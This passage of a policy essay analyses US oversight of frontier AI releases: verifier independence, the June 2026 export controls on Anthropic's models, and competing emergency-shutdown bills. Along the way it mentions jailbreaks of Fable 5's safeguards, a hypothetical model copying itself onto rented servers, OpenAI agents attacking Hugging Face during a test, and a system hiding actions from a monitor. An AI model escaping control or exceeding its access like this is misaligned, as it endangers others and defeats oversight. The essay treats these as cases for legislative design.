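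The FRONTIER Act would remove one cause of this failure, because the people who check the developer would work for someone else. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure. An IVO's employees would not depend on the developer for promotion, and the developer could not withhold their report, because the Under Secretary would receive it at the same time.

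The Act does less about information that nobody volunteers. A developer must give access "upon request", but a verifier who has never heard of a worrying test will not ask for the results. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) criticises the bill for not requiring contemporaneous records. Section 5 requires developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it does not require a developer to record its decisions as it makes them. Congress could require developers to keep a running record and to tell the verifier promptly about any result that might change the verifier's conclusion.

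Employees might fill the gap if they could speak safely. The June draft that preceded the bill protected employees and contractors from retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the July bill did not. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* claims that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting violations. That is slightly overstated, because any member of the public could report a critical safety incident confidentially. But an employee who did so could still lose their job, as the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out.

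A regulator that delegates its work also needs enough expertise to notice when the work is bad. The Under Secretary can order a second assessment to "reproduce or validate" the first, but if the two disagree, someone in the Commerce Department must be able to tell which is right.

### Credit ratings and the choice of verifier

An outside auditor can still depend financially on the company it audits. Firms that sell bonds usually choose and pay the agency that rates them. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a body set up by Congress. It later downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that rating in 2006. Some of the mistaken ratings came from honest errors about house prices, but the agencies also knew that a strict rating could send a customer to a competitor.

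Letting developers choose their verifier can distort the results even if every verifier is honest. If the government assigned one of Kestrel's three verifiers at random, the model would fail two times out of three. If the developer can sound out all three and hire the one that estimates a 2% chance, the model always passes. Frontier models are among the hardest products to assess, and Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that shopping for a favorable opinion distorts results more when products are harder to assess, because honest opinions then differ more.

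This is a serious problem for Fathom's hope that a competitive market will improve verification. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that as Fitch's growth increased competition with the two dominant agencies, ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Competition probably encourages better methods when the customer wants the truth, but a developer close to a launch may want a quick approval.

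Fathom expects verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but catastrophes are too rare to expose a bad verifier quickly. Suppose a strict verifier keeps the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% and a lenient one lets it reach 2%. Over ten years, the strict verifier has a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe and the lenient one an 82% chance. The Under Secretary would learn more from near misses and repeated tests than from waiting for a disaster.

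The Act requires regulations on conflicts of interest and disclosure of verifiers' funding, and Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the verifiers are independent. But the developer still chooses and pays its IVO, and section 5 doesn't stop it from replacing a strict one. Few companies would meet the revenue and spending thresholds, so a verifier could have few clients. If it had four that paid equal fees, it would lose a quarter of its income when one left, even if it had no other tie to the industry.

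Good experimental evidence indicates that changing who chooses and pays auditors can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

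The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of assigning auditors. Pollution is also easier to recheck than the chance of a catastrophe. But a second team could repeat many of an IVO's hacking tests, and the government could collect fees from developers and assign the verifiers itself. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign agencies to certain securities. The final law replaced this with a study, and regulators never set up the system.

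### Immunity from suit

An auditor that might have to compensate victims has a reason to be careful. Section 5 removes most of that reason by making a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The Act takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects vaccine makers during health emergencies. Under that definition, an IVO that acted consistently with its obligations and the regulations has not committed wilful misconduct.

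Gross carelessness is therefore not enough for a claim. If a cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of property without physically injuring anyone, its victims could not sue the verifier even if the verifier had lied. The verifier would lose its licence, and its staff might face prosecution for false statements to the government, but section 5 sets no fine for verifiers.

The case for immunity is that a small organisation cannot insure itself against a $100 billion loss, so without protection perhaps nobody competent would apply. That justifies limiting how much a verifier might owe, but not removing its liability for gross carelessness. Congress could cap damages at, say, five times the assessment fee. A verifier paid $10 million would then owe at most $50 million, which an insurer could cover but the verifier would still want to avoid.

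## What happened when the US government used its own discretion?

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and no federal statute sets out how officials should judge a frontier model before its release. Officials intervened in two major releases in 2026 anyway, using a 2018 export-control law in Anthropic's case and only a request in OpenAI's.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with certain models before public release, but the final version cut this to 30 days (Akin, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, 2026).

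Under section 3 of the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may work with officials to select those partners.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) leaves every agency's existing legal powers untouched. Trump had therefore declined to create a new power to stop a release, but had not ruled out the use of existing ones. The Center for American Progress calls what happened ten days later a "stark contradiction" of the order, though it contradicted the impression the order gave rather than its wording.

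### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and repairing software flaws.

Testers soon found jailbreaks, or ways around Fable's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute got malicious answers within a few hours, and after two more days could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of an attack, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found another jailbreak. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June to express concern.

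The next afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

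Anthropic complied but objected that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

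A second letter, on 26 June, let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. In a brief public explanation, he said his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models and had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear what had changed officials' minds.

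Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but stopped more harmless coding requests. The company also promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power.

### Does a prompt count as an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security explains. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, testified that they did not have to approve this letter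 (S&P Global, 2026).

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

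Both grounds depend on the model being something the law controls. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks a model's weights fit the definition best. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and not its customers.

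Rozenshtein also considers whether individual answers could count as technology if they help someone make or use a controlled hacking tool. That theory would apply to customers, but it would cover only the dangerous answers. A ban on all foreign use would therefore be justified only if Fable's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

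Commerce must also show that using a model remotely is an export. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. When the user is a foreigner inside the United States, access counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code to that person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a reply to a prompt is a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or code.

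The government could answer that a rival can acquire some of Fable's abilities by training its own model on a vast number of Fable's replies, a method called distillation. This is a real danger, and Anthropic has complained of it. But the regulations already exempt a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, from this rule about foreigners inside the country, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Since the regulations treat that laborious extraction as harmless, it would be odd to treat distillation as decisive.

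Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January to extend export controls to remote use. The bill would seem unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. This suggests that Commerce lacks it, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

The breadth of the letter is harder to defend. The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign national, whether a nurse in Canada or an intelligence officer in Beijing. Mayer Brown describes a worldwide requirement on these grounds as "without precedent".

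Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. Rozenshtein found the government's authority at least plausible on its face, and the Harvard essay calls that authority "novel and uncertain". The objection about remote access looks stronger than the government's likely replies, given Commerce's own past opinions. But the weak legal basis did not help Anthropic much in June, because the company had to obey within hours and a lawsuit takes months.

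### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone when two White House offices asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". In its announcement OpenAI objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reported that officials cleared the broad launch on 7 July and that OpenAI set it for 9 July, 13 days after the preview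 began.

OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and no legal order against it is publicly known. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order. He said this after OpenAI had acted in June, so it cannot explain OpenAI's decision, but any developer who heard it would find it hard to regard the next request as optional.

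For the government, a request also has the advantage of being harder to challenge in court than an order. Legion LegalTech could at least ask a court to cancel Lutnick's letter, but a company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June and was not among the chosen partners had no order to challenge, because OpenAI had formally made the decision.

### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

In early August, officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered, but they did not publish it. The Center for American Progress objects that officials could secretly treat the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner, giving Republicans better AI before an election. It presents this as hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that anyone has tried it.

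Some of the secrecy is easy to justify, since published hacking tests would be easier to game and might show attackers which weaknesses worry the government most. But hardly any attacker would benefit from knowing who makes the decision, how long it takes, what makes a partner trusted or how a developer can appeal. The government could publish these details and keep the tests classified.

The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. The companies have since promised external audits and internal controls under it. These measures concern how well a company checks itself, and do not set how capable a model may be before officials intervene. A company that left the accord would probably break no law, though after the events of June it might hesitate to leave without knowing how officials would react.

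### What officials can show for the June order

One argument for official discretion is that officials can act quickly. Lutnick's letter came about a day after Jassy's call, whereas ordinary rulemaking would have taken months. Officials can also act without publicly explaining a jailbreak before anyone has fixed it. Intelligence agencies may know things that no company knows, such as whether a foreign intelligence service is already trying to use a model.

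Two reports hint at intelligence of that kind. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. According to saanyaojha's *The AI Kill Switch*, *The Economist* quoted Senator Mark Warner as saying that the NSA's head had told him Mythos compromised "almost all" of a classified environment within hours. This second-hand account leaves out whether the environment was a test and what access Mythos had at the start. Even if accurate, it concerns how well Mythos can hack, which Anthropic had never denied. It doesn't show that Fable's safeguards had failed.

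Officials gave three reasons for the June order, and each leaves part of it unexplained.

| Reason | Public evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had got past Fable's safeguards | The Amazon report and the British tests | Why defenders also lost Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design |
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Mythos 5's strong hacking ability | Why users in friendly countries needed a licence |
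| The government needed time to protect its own systems | An official's statement to Axios | Why models with comparable hacking ability stayed on sale |

Anthropic tested the first reason by trying Amazon's technique on other models. In one case, Fable had written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic, all eight of the other models it named could write the same kind of demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, removing Fable did not stop anyone from getting that particular ability. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but Amazon and the government had seen the same report and could have checked it. Anthropic also says the government's testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", though only Anthropic has reported their opinion.

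Anthropic's account also has a weak point. In its 12 June statement, it denied receiving any worrying jailbreak that "led to a harmful result", but the British testers had already reported malicious answers and steps of an attack. Perhaps Anthropic did not count test results as harm, but the statement would have led readers to think the safeguards had held up better than they had.

The dates fit the third reason quite well. On the night of the order, an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the national security agencies had hardened their systems. Trump's order had given agencies until 2 July to start or speed up that work, and Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. But Anthropic's new filter was also ready by then, so the dates don't show which of the two mattered.

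Network defenders also lost a tool they were using. Mythos 5 was unavailable for two weeks, even to Anthropic's vetted partners, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The record shows that officials could act fast, but not that the danger required them to act that fast or against both models.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

Anthropic had been in open conflict with the Pentagon since February. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that he had thrown the company out of his building, and wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Officials' private comments also sounded personal. One told Axios, "They screwed us." Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

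Officials deny that this was revenge. In a Politico interview quoted by IAPP, a senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Two weeks later officials also restricted OpenAI, with which they had no such quarrel, and they lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models while the Pentagon dispute was still in court. Neither decision fits well with a campaign to destroy the company.

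The order therefore probably wasn't simple retaliation, but the existing hostility may still have made it harsher. Anthropic faced criminal penalties, while OpenAI got a request. The difference could be because Anthropic had first refused a request, because Fable was already in public use, or because officials disliked the company. Without a published criterion, outsiders can't tell which reason applied, and officials who acted honestly can't prove that they did.

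Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the government had approved Fable beforehand. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy the model, while an official told Axios that the administration had tried to get the company to pause. Both could be true if different offices gave different answers, and Lutnick's remark on 30 June that the review would "ensure alignment across the U.S. Government" suggests that they had. A rule requiring one named official to answer in writing would have prevented this dispute and caused hardly any delay.

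Much of the criticism came from people who want the government to have some power over releases. A commentator in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, who had supported earlier attempts at AI oversight, called export control the "least answerable instrument" available. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who helped write the proposal to regulate AI companies instead of individual models, had a more commercial objection. He said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the administration was urging other countries to buy American AI and had just shown that it might "arbitrarily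 and abruptly" take the best of it away.

Martijn Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had no standard process for evaluating the risk and no proportionate remedy when it found one. Fable's return supports his argument, because Anthropic fixed the reported flaw with a new filter. An order to install such a filter by a fixed date might have achieved as much while keeping the model available to the public.

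### When the state wants a capability and the developer refuses

In June officials held back a capability that a developer was offering, but in the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic, the developer was the one withholding something. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for a refusal that covered fully autonomous weapons as well as domestic surveillance. OpenAI signed its own contract to supply AI for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

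The Pentagon has a respectable argument that a developer should not be able to veto military uses of its AI, just as the maker of a fighter jet does not choose its targets. Nobody elected the developer, while an elected government is responsible for national defence and answers to voters, courts and Congress for how it fights.

But a supplier can normally decline a sale, and the customer can go elsewhere. The Pentagon did, so Anthropic's refusal denied it one company's model but not the capability. The refusal would be much more serious if the country's defence depended on a model that only one developer had. Even then, a supply-chain label would be a strange remedy, because Congress created it for products that an adversary might sabotage.

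Anthropic's court win against the label, in *Anthropic v. DoW*, protects a developer from retaliation for publicly disagreeing with the Pentagon. The ruling does not establish a right to withhold a model from the state, and the Pentagon can still buy from a more accommodating developer. Akin says Trump's June order does not override a contract term that forbids military use, but expects broad terms of that kind to become harder to maintain.

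Control over release could add to that pressure. A developer might be waiting for officials to clear a launch worth billions when the Defense Department asks it to drop a restriction on surveillance. The developer could connect the two even if nobody mentioned them together. No public evidence shows that officials have made such a trade, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice one as long as the criteria and the reasons for each clearance stay secret.

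## Who should act when a danger appears that no rule foresaw?

Officials stopped two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but they had to use an export-control law that Congress had written for other purposes. Legislatures usually have no suitable law for a danger that nobody planned for, and political theorists have argued since the seventeenth century about what officials may do in that situation.

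### Acting first and answering afterwards

In his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that when one house is burning, an official may pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop the flames, even though the law protects that house. Locke called this power "prerogative" and thought it necessary because a legislature is not always sitting, has too many members to act fast and cannot foresee every accident.

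He also thought good rulers were the most dangerous to liberty, because people let them stretch their powers and worse successors then claimed the same ones. In his scheme no judge could settle a dispute between ruler and people, but modern courts can do so, at least after the ruler has acted. In 1849 the head of San Francisco's local government had a house blown up to stop a fire, and the owners sued because they could otherwise have saved more of their goods. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), California's Supreme Court ruled for the official because the destruction had been necessary.

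Bruce Ackerman worried about emergency powers that never end. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed letting the executive act alone for a week or two. After that, it would need a majority of the legislature to continue for two months, 60% for the next two, 70% for the two after that, and 80% for every later extension. South Africa's constitution has a simpler rule that requires a majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

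The rising majorities matter because an expiry date achieves little if the official who wants the power can also extend it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the one over Iran, which Jimmy Carter declared in 1979, for more than four decades.

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that any legal scheme would constrain the executive in a crisis. They argue that legislators and judges know less than the executive and move more slowly, so legislators pass vague laws and both defer to the executive. On their account, public opinion and elections restrain a president far more than statutes do.

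David Dyzenhaus agrees that judges often give way, but thinks they are wrong to. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he especially criticizes "grey holes", where officials follow legal procedures that hardly restrain them, because those procedures make lawless action look respectable. He wants legislatures to design bodies that can properly examine emergency measures, including the secret evidence behind them.

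Courts have a mixed record of restraining officials in emergencies. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the military's reasons for excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and a federal judge did not find until the 1980s that the government had withheld evidence. But in 1952 the Court ordered President Truman to return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, and he obeyed. That case took eight weeks from seizure to judgment, and a law that took that long to restrain officials would often be too late to matter for AI.

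### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, day by day

The FRONTIER Act, a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set up an emergency procedure in advance. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Suppose the imaginary model Kestrel is on public sale when testers find that, during long tasks, it sometimes rents outside servers and tries to copy itself there. Nobody had thought to test for this. The Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can skip the warning by explaining why in writing, but must then promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

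| Day | What section 8 provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. It takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress the order and its preliminary basis |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the decision, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
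| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses after its 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

A developer can shorten the first stage by requesting a hearing early. If it does so on day 1 and the Secretary decides on day 20, the provisional order lapses on day 27 unless a final order has replaced it. If the Secretary never decides, no final order is possible, and the provisional order still ends on day 45. The Secretary cannot then issue a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts are materially different.

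The order can apply only to certain users or purposes, or only while a named safeguard is missing, so the Secretary could let Kestrel stay on sale without the tools it needs to rent servers. The order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. If the developer applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

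Breaking an order can cost $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who breaks one wilfully can also go to prison for up to ten years.

A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the department has published test methods that bear on the danger, it must apply them first and attach the results. If it has published none, it owes no technical assessment, which gives it a reason to publish nothing. There will probably be no method to publish for a danger nobody foresaw. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, whose most important requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not exist yet.

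### When a judge may look at the order

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define this phrase. In federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely true than not." The hearing officer may be someone the Secretary chose.

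Courts may not review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional. A developer who thinks an order punishes it for criticising the Pentagon would have trouble fitting its complaint into that exception. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court can set the order aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

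A provisional order that lapses without a final order may never face ordinary court review. The June export controls lasted 18 days. Under section 8, the Secretary could keep a model off the market for 45 days before a judge could assess the quality of the evidence. Dyzenhaus would have reason to call at least that period a grey hole.

Congress already has a better design in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise a wiretap immediately but must apply to a judge within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let the Secretary stop Kestrel immediately but require a judge's approval within a week. The judge would have to decide on incomplete evidence, as the Secretary does.

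Renewal also needs a stronger check. Each 90-day extension requires a new finding based on current facts, and a developer can challenge it in court. But the Secretary makes every finding, and there is no limit on the number of extensions. Copying Ackerman's rising majorities would be odd, because Congress would have to vote every two months on one company's product. Congress could instead raise the burden of proof with each extension, from adequate evidence to more likely than not, and then to clear and convincing evidence. A danger may be just as real after nine months and no easier to prove, but by then there has been time to pass an ordinary rule.

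### One lawful route

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Limits imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. No other law would authorize such limits unless it expressly mentioned section 8.

Congress tried this in 1978, when it made FISA and the ordinary wiretap law the exclusive means of electronic surveillance inside the country. From 2001 the Bush administration secretly intercepted communications without the warrants FISA required, arguing that the president's own powers and Congress's authorisation of force against al-Qaeda allowed it. This supports Posner and Vermeule less than it seems to, because people could not challenge surveillance they did not know about. But a developer ordered to switch off a model knows about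 the order at once and, with billions of dollars at stake, has a strong reason to sue.

The wording of section 8 leaves an easier way around it, since the exclusivity clause covers only actions taken wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could say that a model poses a lesser threat to national security and return to export controls, roughly as the June letter did when it cited foreign military intelligence. Officials would then have more freedom to act against a smaller danger than a larger one. Congress could close the gap by making the clause cover any order that restricts a model because of what it can do.

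### Four other proposals

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, with Republican Nathaniel Moran as co-sponsor. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no current law guarantees that companies can do this (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in November, Broadband Breakfast reported.

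Anthropic drafted its own bill and showed it to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other part of the government could do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

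In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill. It would let the government block certain models judged unsafe and would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would get.

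The SAFE AI Act is an outline that three House members released on 19 November. One of them, Sara Jacobs, described its emergency power as "targeted" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

| Proposal | Who orders | On what finding | For how long | With what review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Hearing in the department; a court after the final order |
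| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | No limit stated | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not reported | A judge decides before the order |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government; official not reported | The model is unsafe | Not reported | Challenge in federal court |
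| SAFE AI Act outline | The federal government; the sponsors' announcement names no official | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not in the announcement | "Due process", without details in the announcement |

The Kill Switch Act gives officials the most discretion once they can act. A petition does not suspend the order, and it counts as denied if the Secretary has not answered it after five days. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an official's silence ends the order. The Kill Switch Act requires the action to be "proportionate", but a developer could remain under an order for a year without any official having to review the facts again. Defying the order could cost the developer $20 million a day.

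Anthropic's draft protects developers best, and the courts it relies on can act quickly. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. A bigger problem than speed is that government lawyers would have to assemble evidence before anyone could act, when testers may know only that Kestrel is doing something strange. Acting first and going to a judge within seven days seems a better compromise than either Anthropic's draft or section 8.

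### Would these powers have reached Hugging Face?

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill itself, the Secretary could use that power only after determining that an incident "has occurred". An incident short of catastrophe would be enough, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage from behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend, or a system hiding one of its actions from a monitor.

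The attack on Hugging Face shows the limits of the bill. A covered incident must happen outside "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents began their attack during an internal test. The Secretary could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once the agents broke into another company. But the bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If that revenue must come from the particular model, a model launched in June would escape the law until at least the following January. The Secretary can update these definitions by rule and should probably start with the revenue requirement.

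Section 8 has the opposite weakness. It clearly covers development and internal use, so it would not matter that the attack began inside OpenAI, but the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might have made that case about agents that were still loose and attacking other companies, but they could hardly have made it about a breach that was over.

### Slow dangers and dangers of the wrong kind

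*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on Bureau of AI, a blog for risk managers, points out that these proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe, though many dangers would not look like one.

Suppose hospitals use the same model to calculate drug doses, and an update introduces an error that kills 60 patients in a night. Section 8 would not apply, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only three things: helping with weapons, committing cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escaping control. Anthropic's draft has a similar list. The Kill Switch Act would cover the dosing model if the company met the revenue test, because the only other requirement is that unintended behaviour killed at least ten people. A law that describes the harm is better for unforeseen dangers than one that lists the causes.

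Now suppose criminals use Kestrel for 2,000 attacks that each cost a small firm $1 million. The total is $2 billion, twice the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but the Act counts only damage from "a single incident", and each attack is far below the threshold. The Kill Switch Act doesn't clearly help either, since the criminals intended the attacks and the company may say its model did what its users asked.

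The third kind of danger grows gradually. A developer might let its models do 10% of its safety research this year, 40% next year and 90% the year after, until nobody on the staff can check the work. Each month looks much like the last, and the risk doesn't become imminent on any particular day.

The word "imminent" may exclude less than it seems to. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. The Supreme Court interpreted similar wording in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated soil, and held that an "imminent" endangerment must be a threat that exists now, although people may feel its effects later. On that reading, the Secretary could act against the developer in the example if one foreseeable incident might eventually kill more than 50 people. A court might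 resist this reading because it would extend an emergency power to nearly every dangerous model.

The other proposals differ in how well they cover slow harm. The SAFE AI outline requires "serious and immediate danger" and Anthropic's draft has an imminence test, so both leave little room for it. The Senate negotiators' draft could cover slow harm if the final text keeps "unsafe" and doesn't also require the danger to be imminent. The Kill Switch Act might catch a slow loss of control early, because a single concealed action qualifies, but it could do nothing about growing dependence on models that behave well.

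California may go further than any of them. In November Governor Newsom published recommendations that would make companies disclose how much computing power they devote to automated AI research and let the state restrict that research if it posed a catastrophic risk, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The recommendations would also let the state order a shutdown in an emergency, and the order would stand while the company appealed.

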